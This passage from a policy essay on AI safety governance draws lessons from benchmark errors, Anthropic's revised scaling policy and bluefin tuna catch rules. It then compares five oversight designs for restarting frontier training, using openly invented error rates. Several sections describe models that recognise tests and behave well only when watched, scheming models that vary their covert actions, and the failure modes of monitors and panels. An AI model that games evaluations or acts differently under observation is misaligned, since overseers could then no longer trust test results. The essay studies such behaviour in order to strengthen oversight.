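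FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI maintains, needed a larger repair. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. About three months later, in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version of the hardest tier and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes the strongest models from one another.

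These errors survived for months or years in public benchmarks that many people study closely. Far fewer people would see safety tests that a regulator keeps secret, so errors in them could last longer.

### When the owner rewrites the floor

An owner may also change a floor because it has become hard to meet. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied capability levels to required safeguards. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that it also included a commitment to pause. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures.

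Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Anthropic (2026) explained that its capability levels were more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial left the question open, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic also thought one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It cited the research institute RAND, which considers the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Governments had also been slow to act on AI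 safety. Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguard levels so that it met them easily, but thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

The company now separates what it will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It publishes safety goals, which it calls nonbinding, and grades its own progress on them. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months, which outside experts must review in certain circumstances.

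According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and some conclude that such promises from any AI company are worthless. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post by someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change, replies that the company could always revise the policy. The old text said Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the post accepts that Anthropic let people believe it had bound itself. A commenter on the post objects that Anthropic could have made the pledge conditional on rivals making similar ones from the start, if that was what it meant.

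Anthropic's reasons support changing the measurements better than they support dropping the pledge to pause. When a test is ambiguous, a developer can presume danger, and Anthropic had been doing this by adding safeguards whenever it was unsure. The argument for dropping the pledge rests mainly on competitors and governments, and a panel should not accept a rival's progress as grounds for an override. In Anthropic's defence, it rewrote the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it wasn't escaping a pause already in force. But a company often learns that a limit will bind shortly before it does, when it also has the most reason to change that limit.

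Anthropic did not need anyone outside the company to agree to the change, which took effect the day it was announced. Other companies have similar freedom. METR found in December 2025 that all twelve published company safety policies provided for updates, while only eight set conditions for halting development. Publishing the text does help with smaller fixes. In April, Anthropic defined its threshold for AI research ability more clearly after readers pointed out unclear wording.

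### A catch limit set by formula

Fisheries managers have faced this conflict of interest for longer, since the countries that set a catch limit also want to catch fish. The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) sets a worldwide catch limit for this valuable species and divides it among its members, including Japan, Australia and Indonesia. By 2011 the spawning stock had fallen to between 3% and 7% of its original size, according to CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011). Members had disagreed about how many fish remained and how to count them, and CCSBT acknowledges that its decision-making had broken down.

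They resolved this by agreeing on a formula in advance. Takahashi, Tsuda and Itoh (2025), in *Adaptive management for southern bluefin tuna*, define a *management procedure* as a rule that uses steps agreed beforehand to calculate a catch limit from fishing and survey data. Scientists built computer models covering the plausible ways the stock might behave, then tested candidate formulas in these simulated futures, including pessimistic ones with few young fish. The commission chose a formula in 2011 and adopted a replacement, the Cape Town Procedure, in 2019. The current target is a 50% chance that by 2035 the stock's capacity to reproduce will exceed 30% of its original level.

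Every three years, the scientists calculate

new limit = current limit × (1 + *C* + *K*) × *G*

*C* depends on how many fish Japanese longline boats catch for a given effort. *K* depends on the trend in breeding adults, which scientists infer from the number of close relatives among DNA samples. *G* depends on the number of two-year-olds. To estimate that number, scientists take tissue from young fish, release them and look for the same DNA in the next year's catch. In one round they sampled 6,480 fish and found 67 of them among 11,932 caught later, which implies about 1.15 million two-year-olds (6,480 × 11,932 / 67).

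CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) gives the latest calculation. The number of two-year-olds was within its neutral range, so *G* was 1. The catch-rate index averaged 1.99, above the 1.42 threshold for an increase, so *C* was 0.9 × (1.99 / 1.42 − 1), or 0.361. *K* was 0.008. The formula therefore gave an increase of 37%, or 7,633 tonnes, but no single change may exceed 3,000 tonnes, so the annual limit for 2027 to 2029 rose from 20,647 to 23,647 tonnes.

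### Exceptional circumstances

A separate protocol, CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*, lets scientists advise departing from the formula only in *exceptional circumstances*, when the formula's result would be highly risky or highly inappropriate. It rules out small adjustments, or "tinkering". The triggers include a measurement outside the simulated range, missing data, important new knowledge about the fish, a substantial change in how boats operate, and catches above the limit. The scientific committee checks for these every year, assesses the stock in depth every three years, and reviews the formula's performance every six.

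If the committee finds a trigger, it must judge in the same year how severe the problem is and advise the commission. It may recommend a different limit, more data or a new formula. If the limit may be too high, the formula's result should become an upper bound. If the limit may be too low, the result "could be a minimum", which is a weaker instruction. An urgent new stock assessment then determines the size of the change, and the commission decides.

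The committee has used the protocol repeatedly:

| Year | What the scientists considered | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A very low count of young fish, at the edge of the tested range | No change to the limit, and further analysis |
| 2014 to 2016 | Catches that members might not have counted | No urgent change to the limit. Members agreed on a common definition of their catch |
| 2019 to 2022 | A suspiciously high catch rate for 2018 | No change to the limit. Scientists tested and adopted a new way to calculate the rate |
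| 2025 | Changes to the tagging programme after members cut its funding | No change to the limit. Members restored the funding for 2026 |
| 2026 | A very high catch rate for 2025 | No change to the planned increase |

Preece, Davies and Hillary (2017) report in *Meta-rules and exceptional circumstances considerations* that members' declared catches exceeded the limit by 477 tonnes in 2013 and 324 tonnes in 2014. Scientists later designed the Cape Town Procedure to tolerate some unreported fishing, so that it would not keep triggering the protocol.

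The committee held off on repairing the 2018 figure. *Meta-rules* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2020) explains that the statistical model had predicted high catch rates in areas where nobody had fished. A corrected series was available, but nobody had tested the formula with it. The scientists used the old series for that year's decision because they had checked that the flaw did not affect the result, though the corrected series would have allowed slightly more fishing. They adopted a tested replacement in 2022.

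The tagging case involved a less visible way to weaken a limit. Members kept the formula but cut the budget for one of its measurements. *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (Preece, Davies and Hillary, 2025) treated the cut as an exceptional circumstance because a change in the data would require a new formula and a new round of simulations. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share of southern bluefin tuna catch* (2025) reports that members restored full funding that October, but only for a year.

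The latest case is harder to defend because almost the whole increase for 2027 to 2029 came from the catch rate. Without it, the limit would have risen by about 174 tonnes instead of 3,000. Preece and colleagues had already warned that boats were fishing in fewer areas, that high estimates for unfished areas had reappeared, and that the 2024 figure was at the edge of the tested range. CCSBT reports that the 2025 figure was exceptional, but that the committee kept its advice because the trend was positive and it considered the risk to the stock low. The 3,000-tonne cap makes this decision more reasonable, because the limit would have been the same even if the average index had been 18% lower, at about 1.64.

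The scientists did not recommend a different limit in any of these cases. That may mean that the formula was robust, as its designers intended, or that scientists are reluctant to disturb an agreement that took years to reach. The stock has recovered from 23% to about 28% of its original reproductive capacity in three years, and CCSBT now expects to reach its target by 2028. Several strong generations of young fish probably helped, so the recovery is only partial evidence that the formula works.

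Members also gave themselves more discretion, and since 2021 they have been able to consider data from the sashimi market and Australian tuna ranches before choosing a limit. The Pew Charitable Trusts, an American nonprofit, wants the formula's result to apply automatically, though a Pew officer told Mongabay that members had so far always used it. The rule for Atlantic bluefin tuna is stricter. ICCAT, the commission responsible for that species, must adopt the formula's limits unless its scientists find exceptional circumstances (ICCAT 2023). An AI regime should prefer the Atlantic rule, because commercial pressure to discard a result will be strongest when the result is bad.

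### The same protocol for AI floors

An AI regulator could follow the tuna scientists' sequence.

1. Test the floor before adopting it. No simulation of AI development is as well grounded as a model of a fish population, so testers would instead apply the floor to models with faults that researchers had planted and to older models with a known record. They would note how often it passed a bad model, and under what conditions.
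2. Check for triggers every three months and before every restart decision. People who do not work for the applicant should do the checking.
3. Judge within 30 days how serious the problem is, and whether it makes the floor too easy or too hard.
4. If the floor may be too easy, stop treating a pass as sufficient, but let a failure keep blocking the restart. This corresponds to treating the tuna formula's result as an upper bound. If the floor may be too hard, leave it in place while the company seeks an override.
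5. Repair the floor, and test the repaired version before relying on it.

The triggers need levels, set in advance, or the panel will argue about each one:

| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| A new training method | The floor relies on monitors that read a model's reasoning, and a new method makes models reason without writing it out | Repeat the planted-fault tests on a model trained the new way |
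| Models recognise the test | Signs of recognition appear in more than an agreed share of runs | Stop relying on passes, and build less obvious tests |
| Scores at the ceiling | Two successive models get a perfect score | Add harder tasks |
| Missing data | A company withdraws access, or an evaluator loses funding | Treat the floor as unmet until the data return |
| Surprises in use | Misbehaviour in ordinary work exceeds what the tests predicted | Investigate before the next restart |

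The level for test recognition can be calculated. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction *a* of test runs, then

true rate = measured rate / (1 − *a*)

A model that measures 0.08% against a limit of 0.1% is therefore over the limit if it recognises more than 20% of the runs as tests, while one that measures 0.01% would have to recognise more than 90%. The trigger should be stricter for models close to the floor. It also depends on testers detecting recognition that may not be visible.

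An AI panel should act on its triggers more readily than the tuna scientists have. If members overfish a stock for three years, the annual data would show the decline, and the stock can usually recover under a lower limit. But a panel that allows training that produces an uncontrollable model may have no chance to correct its decision.

### Updating a compute limit

The compute limits in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would need changing early. MIRI's current best guess for the limit is 10^24 FLOP, and it imagines the treaty taking effect in one or two years. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling to a third each year, negotiators would by then have to set the limit between 1 and 3 × 10^23 FLOP to permit the same capabilities. MIRI thinks the recent fall has been faster.

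Once the treaty was in force, inspectors would probably allow monitored runs to use only algorithms that predate it, which should slow this drift. Setting the limit might also become easier. *Scaling laws*, the formulas that predict a model's error from its training compute, assume that algorithms and data stay the same. Both are changing today, but MIRI thinks scaling laws could support solid predictions if a halt had effectively stopped progress on algorithms and data.

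The weak point is that the United States and China can veto the technical body's cuts to the limit as well as its increases. If one state's companies had found more efficient algorithms, that state could block a cut, and the unchanged limit would permit increasingly capable models. A better rule would keep the veto for increases and let the technical body lower the limit on its own evidence, provided it justified the cut to the states within a few months.

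### Rules for amendment

The same asymmetry suits most floors. Tightening a floor wrongly causes a false hold, which a later amendment can end, while loosening it wrongly can cause a false resumption. A regulator could therefore tighten at once but loosen only after public notice and in limited steps, as with the 3,000-tonne cap. The size of the steps determines how long a justified loosening takes. If a floor stands at 0.1% and good evidence supports 0.3%, steps of at most 25% a year would take five years, while steps of 50% every six months would take 18 months.

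Over time, this rule can make floors stricter than the evidence warrants, because each alarm tightens them in a day and undoing a mistaken change takes a year or more. The regulator should have to justify any emergency tightening with new evidence after six months. If it can't, it should restore the old level in one step, without the usual limits on loosening.

A second rule would bar an applicant from changing its own floor, and bar anyone from loosening a floor while a case is pending. The applicant could still submit evidence. Under this rule, Anthropic could have proposed dropping its pledge, but someone else would have decided. No body existed to make that decision. A company in that position could at least give 90 days' notice and publish the objections it received. The rule would also have let OpenAI raise its security requirements during the August pause but not relax them.

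SWE-bench Verified raises a problem for this rule. Suppose a company misses a floor during a pending case and then proves that half the test items were faulty. Refusing any change would hold back a possibly safe model because of a test known to be broken. The panel could instead discard the faulty items, check the rest for faults that inflate scores, and rerun the test for that model. Any permanent change would wait until the case was over.

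The regulator should also score older models on every new test. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a new limit is stricter. Suppose the limit is 0.1%, and model A misbehaves in 0.08% of runs and model B in 0.15%. A tougher test then finds 0.4% for A and 0.9% for B. A new limit of 0.5% would still pass A and fail B. A limit of 1% might look prudent for a tougher test, but it would pass both models and so loosen the floor. FrontierMath scores, for example, are hard to compare over time. When its hardest tier launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5% on 50 problems, while Astra's 97.6% was on a corrected set of 43. Comparing the two figures mixes the models' progress with changes in the test. Re-scoring requires developers to keep old models and let testers run them.

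Finally, reviews should have fixed dates. CCSBT schedules its stock assessments and performance reviews for years in which it does not calculate a new limit, so members don't debate the method while looking at the number it has just produced. An AI regulator could likewise close its reviews to companies with a restart pending. Its reviews would need to be much more frequent than every six years, because FrontierMath's hardest tier went from launch to saturation in 14 months. A quarterly check for triggers and a full annual review seem more realistic.

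Opponents of a floor could still undermine it by delaying its review. If a review is more than three months late, passes under that floor should stop counting, which gives companies a reason to want the review done. This rule would also give opponents of a restart a reason to delay the review, so the regulator should appoint the reviewers and fund the tests several years ahead. CCSBT's members restored funding for tagging for 2026 only, so the programme depended on another vote a year later.

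## Five designs compared on the same cases

Amendment protocols, overrides and second keys all take time and money, and a regime could omit any of them. Five designs cover the main choices. In design A, a result that meets the floor is enough to restart training. Design B also requires an expert panel's approval, and nobody can waive the floor. C is B with an override to resume, D is B with a second key, and E is B with an amendment protocol like the tuna scientists'.

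### Error rates from invented figures

Nobody has measured how often an AI floor or panel gets a restart wrong, so the figures in this table are invented.

| Step | Safe restarts that get through | Unsafe restarts that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 90% | 20% |
| Panel, when the floor is met | 85% | 25% |
| Panel overriding a missed floor (C only) | 40% | 5% |
| Second key (D only) | 90% | 30% |

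The floor's and the panel's errors are independent, so an unsafe model that passes the floor is no more likely than any other unsafe model to pass the panel. B allows 5% of unsafe restarts (0.2 × 0.25) and 76.5% of safe ones (0.9 × 0.85), so its false hold rate is 23.5%. The override in C adds four percentage points to both rates (0.8 × 0.05 for unsafe restarts and 0.1 × 0.4 for safe ones). With its second key, D allows 30% of the unsafe restarts that B allows and 90% of the safe ones.

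| Design | False resumption | False hold | Chance of safety needed beforehand for approval to mean 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: floor alone | 20% | 10% | 96% |
| B: hard floor and panel | 5% | 23.5% | 87% |
| C: B with override | 9% | 19.5% | 87% after a pass, 99% after an override |
| D: B with second key | 1.5% | 31.2% | 68% |
| E: B with amendment | 5% | 23.5% | 87% |

The last column uses the same odds calculation as the earlier one for overrides. Under D, a safe restart is about 46 times as likely to win approval as an unsafe one, so approval can raise the probability that a restart is safe to 99% even if its safety was fairly doubtful beforehand. An override under C only returns the odds to where they were before the test. E matches B because E's protocol does nothing while the floor is working.

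If safe and unsafe restarts are equally likely, half the restarts that C's override allows are unsafe, so C beats B only when a false resumption is less bad than a false hold. D's false hold rate is 7.65 points higher than B's and its false resumption rate is 3.5 points lower, so D beats B once a false resumption is about 2.2 times as bad as a false hold. B beats A once it is 0.9 times as bad. Anyone who thinks a false resumption is 99 times as bad would choose D by a wide margin.

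*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models this trade-off in a company where two fallible managers sort good projects from bad ones. Requiring both managers to approve is better when the projects they disagree on would lose money on average. B adds a panel to A for the same reason, and the panel's refusals after a pass stop 15% of unsafe restarts and 13.5% of safe ones.

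Sah and Stiglitz also found that an organisation can reduce both errors by requiring several approvals and then having a separate set of reviewers reconsider rejected projects. A resumption test could do this by letting a refused company apply again. With two independent attempts under D, false resumption would be 3% and false hold 9.7%, both lower than with a single attempt under A, B or C. But the second attempt would take more time and need new tests, new evidence and different reviewers. Their later *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) lists working hours and delays in reaching agreement among the known drawbacks of committees.

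B's results depend mostly on the independence assumption. If the panel relies on the floor's test and approves 70% of the unsafe cases that passed it, B's false resumption rate rises from 5% to 14%. If the panel still refuses 15% of safe cases, B beats A only when a false resumption is at least 2.25 times as bad as a false hold. A second key is more valuable when the panel is this weak, provided the key's holder collects separate evidence.

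### When the model recognised the test

Suppose some unsafe models recognise the test and behave well in it, raising the share that meet the floor from 20% to 70%. Design A then lets 70% of unsafe restarts go ahead. If the panel and second keyholder judge independently, B lets through 17.5%, C 19% and D about 5%. If the panel relies on the test as before, B lets through 49%.

The panel therefore has to work out whether recognising the test changed what the model did, but research findings on this conflict. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. But *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites tests for scheming in which models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned about being evaluated, and more when researchers removed that reasoning. Each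 finding could be true of different models, so the panel needs evidence about the model it is reviewing. *A Calibrated Instrument* also describes an experiment in which researchers adjusted a model's internal activations during a test and got it to behave as it did with real users. A panel could ask for the floor's test to be rerun that way, though only people with access to the model's internals could do it.

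Counting how often a model mentions being tested is a poor substitute. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), these counts give only a lower bound on how often models recognize tests, and models that don't reason in writing mention being tested less than 1% of the time. Less obvious tests may not solve the problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the dangers testers care about arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to models, so a model could reasonably suspect a test from the task itself.

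Under A, the company can truthfully say that it met the condition, and only the people who set the floor are accountable. Under B and C, the panel members who relied on the result have to defend it. D also has the advantage that an outside keyholder can decline to judge. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an evaluator that refused to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model said too often that it was being tested. If that evaluator had held a second key, its refusal would have stopped a restart, and the hold might have lasted for months while someone built a better test.

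Under E's protocol, the trigger would fire and the panel would have to ignore the pass. This keeps the false resumption rate closer to 17.5% than to 49% and requires the regulator to start building a replacement.

### When a broken test fails a safe system

If a scoring bug makes half of all safe models miss the floor, false holds rise to 50% under A, 57.5% under B and 62% under D. The panel may know about the bug and still be unable to act, so the company can appeal only to whoever wrote the floor.

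C does better, at 37.5%, and would do even better if the panel could prove the fault. It is also the quickest, since an override can be done in days. E takes weeks, because the panel has to repair the test and run it again. But E also corrects the floor for the next company, and the regulator who changed it is accountable for the new version.

Some faults are much harder to prove than a bug. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models may act misaligned because they think researchers want to see it. Even when models were told that they were talking to real users, the estimated probability that they took the setting for an evaluation stayed between 15% and 55%. A company whose agents broke the rules in a test will find this explanation attractive, and the explanation might be correct.

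This explanation is still a dangerous ground for an override. The paper acknowledges that a sophisticated schemer might choose to look misaligned even when it recognises a test. A model that breaks rules to please a researcher might also break them to please a customer. Under C, a panel could accept the explanation if it was well argued, whereas under E the company would have to show that the misbehaviour disappears in a new test without the cues that invited it. That evidence justifies a wait of a few weeks.

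### When a rival has restarted

A rival's restart makes a false hold worse, but it doesn't change the company's test results or the chance that its own model is dangerous. If a false resumption was 99 times as bad as a false hold, and a false hold becomes twice as bad, the highest acceptable chance of danger rises from 1% to about 2%. The government that set the ratio should make that change openly, because a panel that makes it privately will appear to have found the model safer.

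Whether D stays ahead of B after the change depends on how many proposed restarts are unsafe. The cost of a false hold would have to rise about 45-fold before B overtook D if half are unsafe, but only 2.4-fold if 5% are.

Delay matters more in a race. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the floor's tests take three weeks, the panel two and the second keyholder three, a restart takes three weeks under A, five under B and eight under D. Letting the panel and the second keyholder work at the same time cuts D to six weeks.

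Pressure to resume can weaken each design in a different way. Under A, it falls on whoever controls the floor, and a company that controls its own floor can rewrite it, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Under B, the panel may quietly ask for less evidence. Under C, the panel can officially yield to the pressure unless the rules exclude a rival's progress as a reason. E needs its ban on loosening a floor during a pending case to resist the pressure.

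If two rival states hold the keys in D, a state that restarts in breach of the agreement could still veto the other's restart, so its key should lapse when inspectors confirm the breach. Whether to remain bound at all is better settled outside the test, through a withdrawal clause. A government that uses the clause has to answer for leaving, and no expert has to call an unsafe model safe. Finke justifies his withdrawal clause with the case of an outside state that gets enough chips to catch up, and he would leave the clause out if no such state existed.

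### When the developer presses the panel

Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter than the one Amodei recommends, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes this to competition and to investors who want new models quickly. The article also reports that Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and that by the end of the month they had fallen below the $83 offering price.

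When its pretraining delay ends in January, Anthropic will judge whether it has reached the "higher standard of alignment and security" that Amodei described. It has announced that it fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, but that number doesn't show how many serious problems remain. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

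OpenAI has left itself similar discretion. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company will keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it feels that its safeguards are adequate. It had good reason to do so, because its own agents had found weaknesses in almost every service that still connected the training systems to the outside. But internet access is useful for training, and "adequate" is not defined by a numerical threshold or decided by a named judge, so the company will be under pressure to accept weaker safeguards.

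Suppose such pressure makes the panel approve 50% of the unsafe cases that meet the floor, up from 25%, and override the floor for 20% of the unsafe cases that miss it, up from 5%. False resumption rises to 10% under B and 26% under C, making C worse than A, which stays at 20%. A hard floor limits how many unsafe cases a weak panel can let through. Even if the panel approved everything, B would let through 20% of unsafe cases and D 6%, whereas C would let through all of them.

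Under D, the developer also has to persuade a body it doesn't pay. Under E, the likely tactic is to claim the test is faulty. Panels also need to see the documents a company actually works from. In thezvi, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and also kept its own policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will file one document for the law and use another "for real".

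A panel under pressure to approve may put off refusing, which also causes delay because the company can't start fixing problems until it gets an answer. A firm deadline would help in every design that has a panel.

### When a new training method lies outside the tested range

A new method can make a floor meaningless without anyone noticing. In the worst case, the test distinguishes safe from unsafe models no better than chance, and 90% of both meet the floor. The false resumption rate is then 90% under A, 22.5% under B, 23% under C and about 7% under D. These figures are optimistic for every design with a panel, because they assume that experts judge the new kind of model as well as they judged the old ones.

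Only E has a set response, which is to repeat the planted-fault tests on models trained the new way. This could be the slowest procedure, since the developer would have to train another 59 models for the hidden-objective floor alone. A company with a safe model would lose months, but at that point nobody can yet say that the model is safe. Under C, the company could argue that an old test doesn't apply to a new method and ask for an override after missing a floor. The argument is sound, but accepting it would remove the only evidence without replacing it.

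The protocol also depends on someone learning that the method is new. Companies guard their training methods closely, and even METR's team at Anthropic can't see the model's architecture. Mowshowitz thinks companies have only partly kept their promises of employee-like access because they have intellectual property to hide. A developer should therefore be required to declare a change of method, and its approval should lapse if it doesn't.

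Meta's safety framework shows how an amendment can go wrong in this situation, because Meta rewrites its own rules during its own pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company half marks for its policy of stopping development until controls are sufficient. When a model appears to make a new threat possible, Meta pauses, applies interim measures, studies the threat, updates its framework and keeps investigating if nothing else would prevent the harm. Under E, somebody else would update the framework.

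According to Diario TI, Amodei's proposed law would have a qualified agency set the capability thresholds, and regulators could block models that pass them without matching improvements in safety. His essay gives no values for the thresholds, so the agency could set them for methods that don't exist yet, but for now nobody can tell how strict the law would be.

### Accountability and adaptation

The grades in this table are judgements based on the five situations.

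| Design | Who answers for a restart | Accountability | Adaptation | Main source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Whoever set the floor | High on whether the company followed the rule, low on whether the rule was sound | Low | Testing |
| B | The panel | High | Medium: the panel can stop a model that passed a bad test but can't rescue one that failed it | The panel's review |
| C | The panel, and anyone who reviews its overrides | Medium: the reasons are public, but the real limit can drift | Medium: quick in a single case, with no lasting repair | Review of the reasons |
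| D | Both authorities | High if each publishes its own reasons, lower if each can blame the other | Medium: another source of evidence, and another party that can't waive a bad floor | The second decision, and any bargaining over it |
| E | The panel for the restart, the regulator for the floor | High | High | Testing the repaired floor |

Different figures would change some of the rankings by error severity. C's ranking against B is the most sensitive, because it depends on how well the panel chooses its exceptions. If the panel made exceptions for 1% of unsafe models instead of 5%, C would beat B as long as a false resumption was less than five times as bad as a false hold. The studies of judges and hiring managers give little reason to expect such careful choices. If the panel made exceptions for 15%, C would beat B only if a false resumption was less than a third as bad as a false hold.

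D's lead depends on the second keyholder not refusing too many safe restarts. If that keyholder were a rival state that approved only 60% of them, the point at which D beats B would rise from 2.2 times to nearly nine times.

The share of proposed restarts that are unsafe matters even more. If a false resumption is 99 times as bad and 5% of proposed restarts are unsafe, the order from best to worst is D, B, C, A. If only 1% are unsafe, B and C tie for first, followed by A and then D.

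Ranking E with the error model requires a guess at how often tests break. If one test in ten had the scoring bug described above, B's average false hold rate would rise from 23.5% to 26.9%. E's would stay close to 23.5%, apart from the weeks each repair took. E's advantage grows if tests break more often or if the faults let unsafe models through. SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath both needed corrections, so faults in new safety tests are unlikely to be rare.
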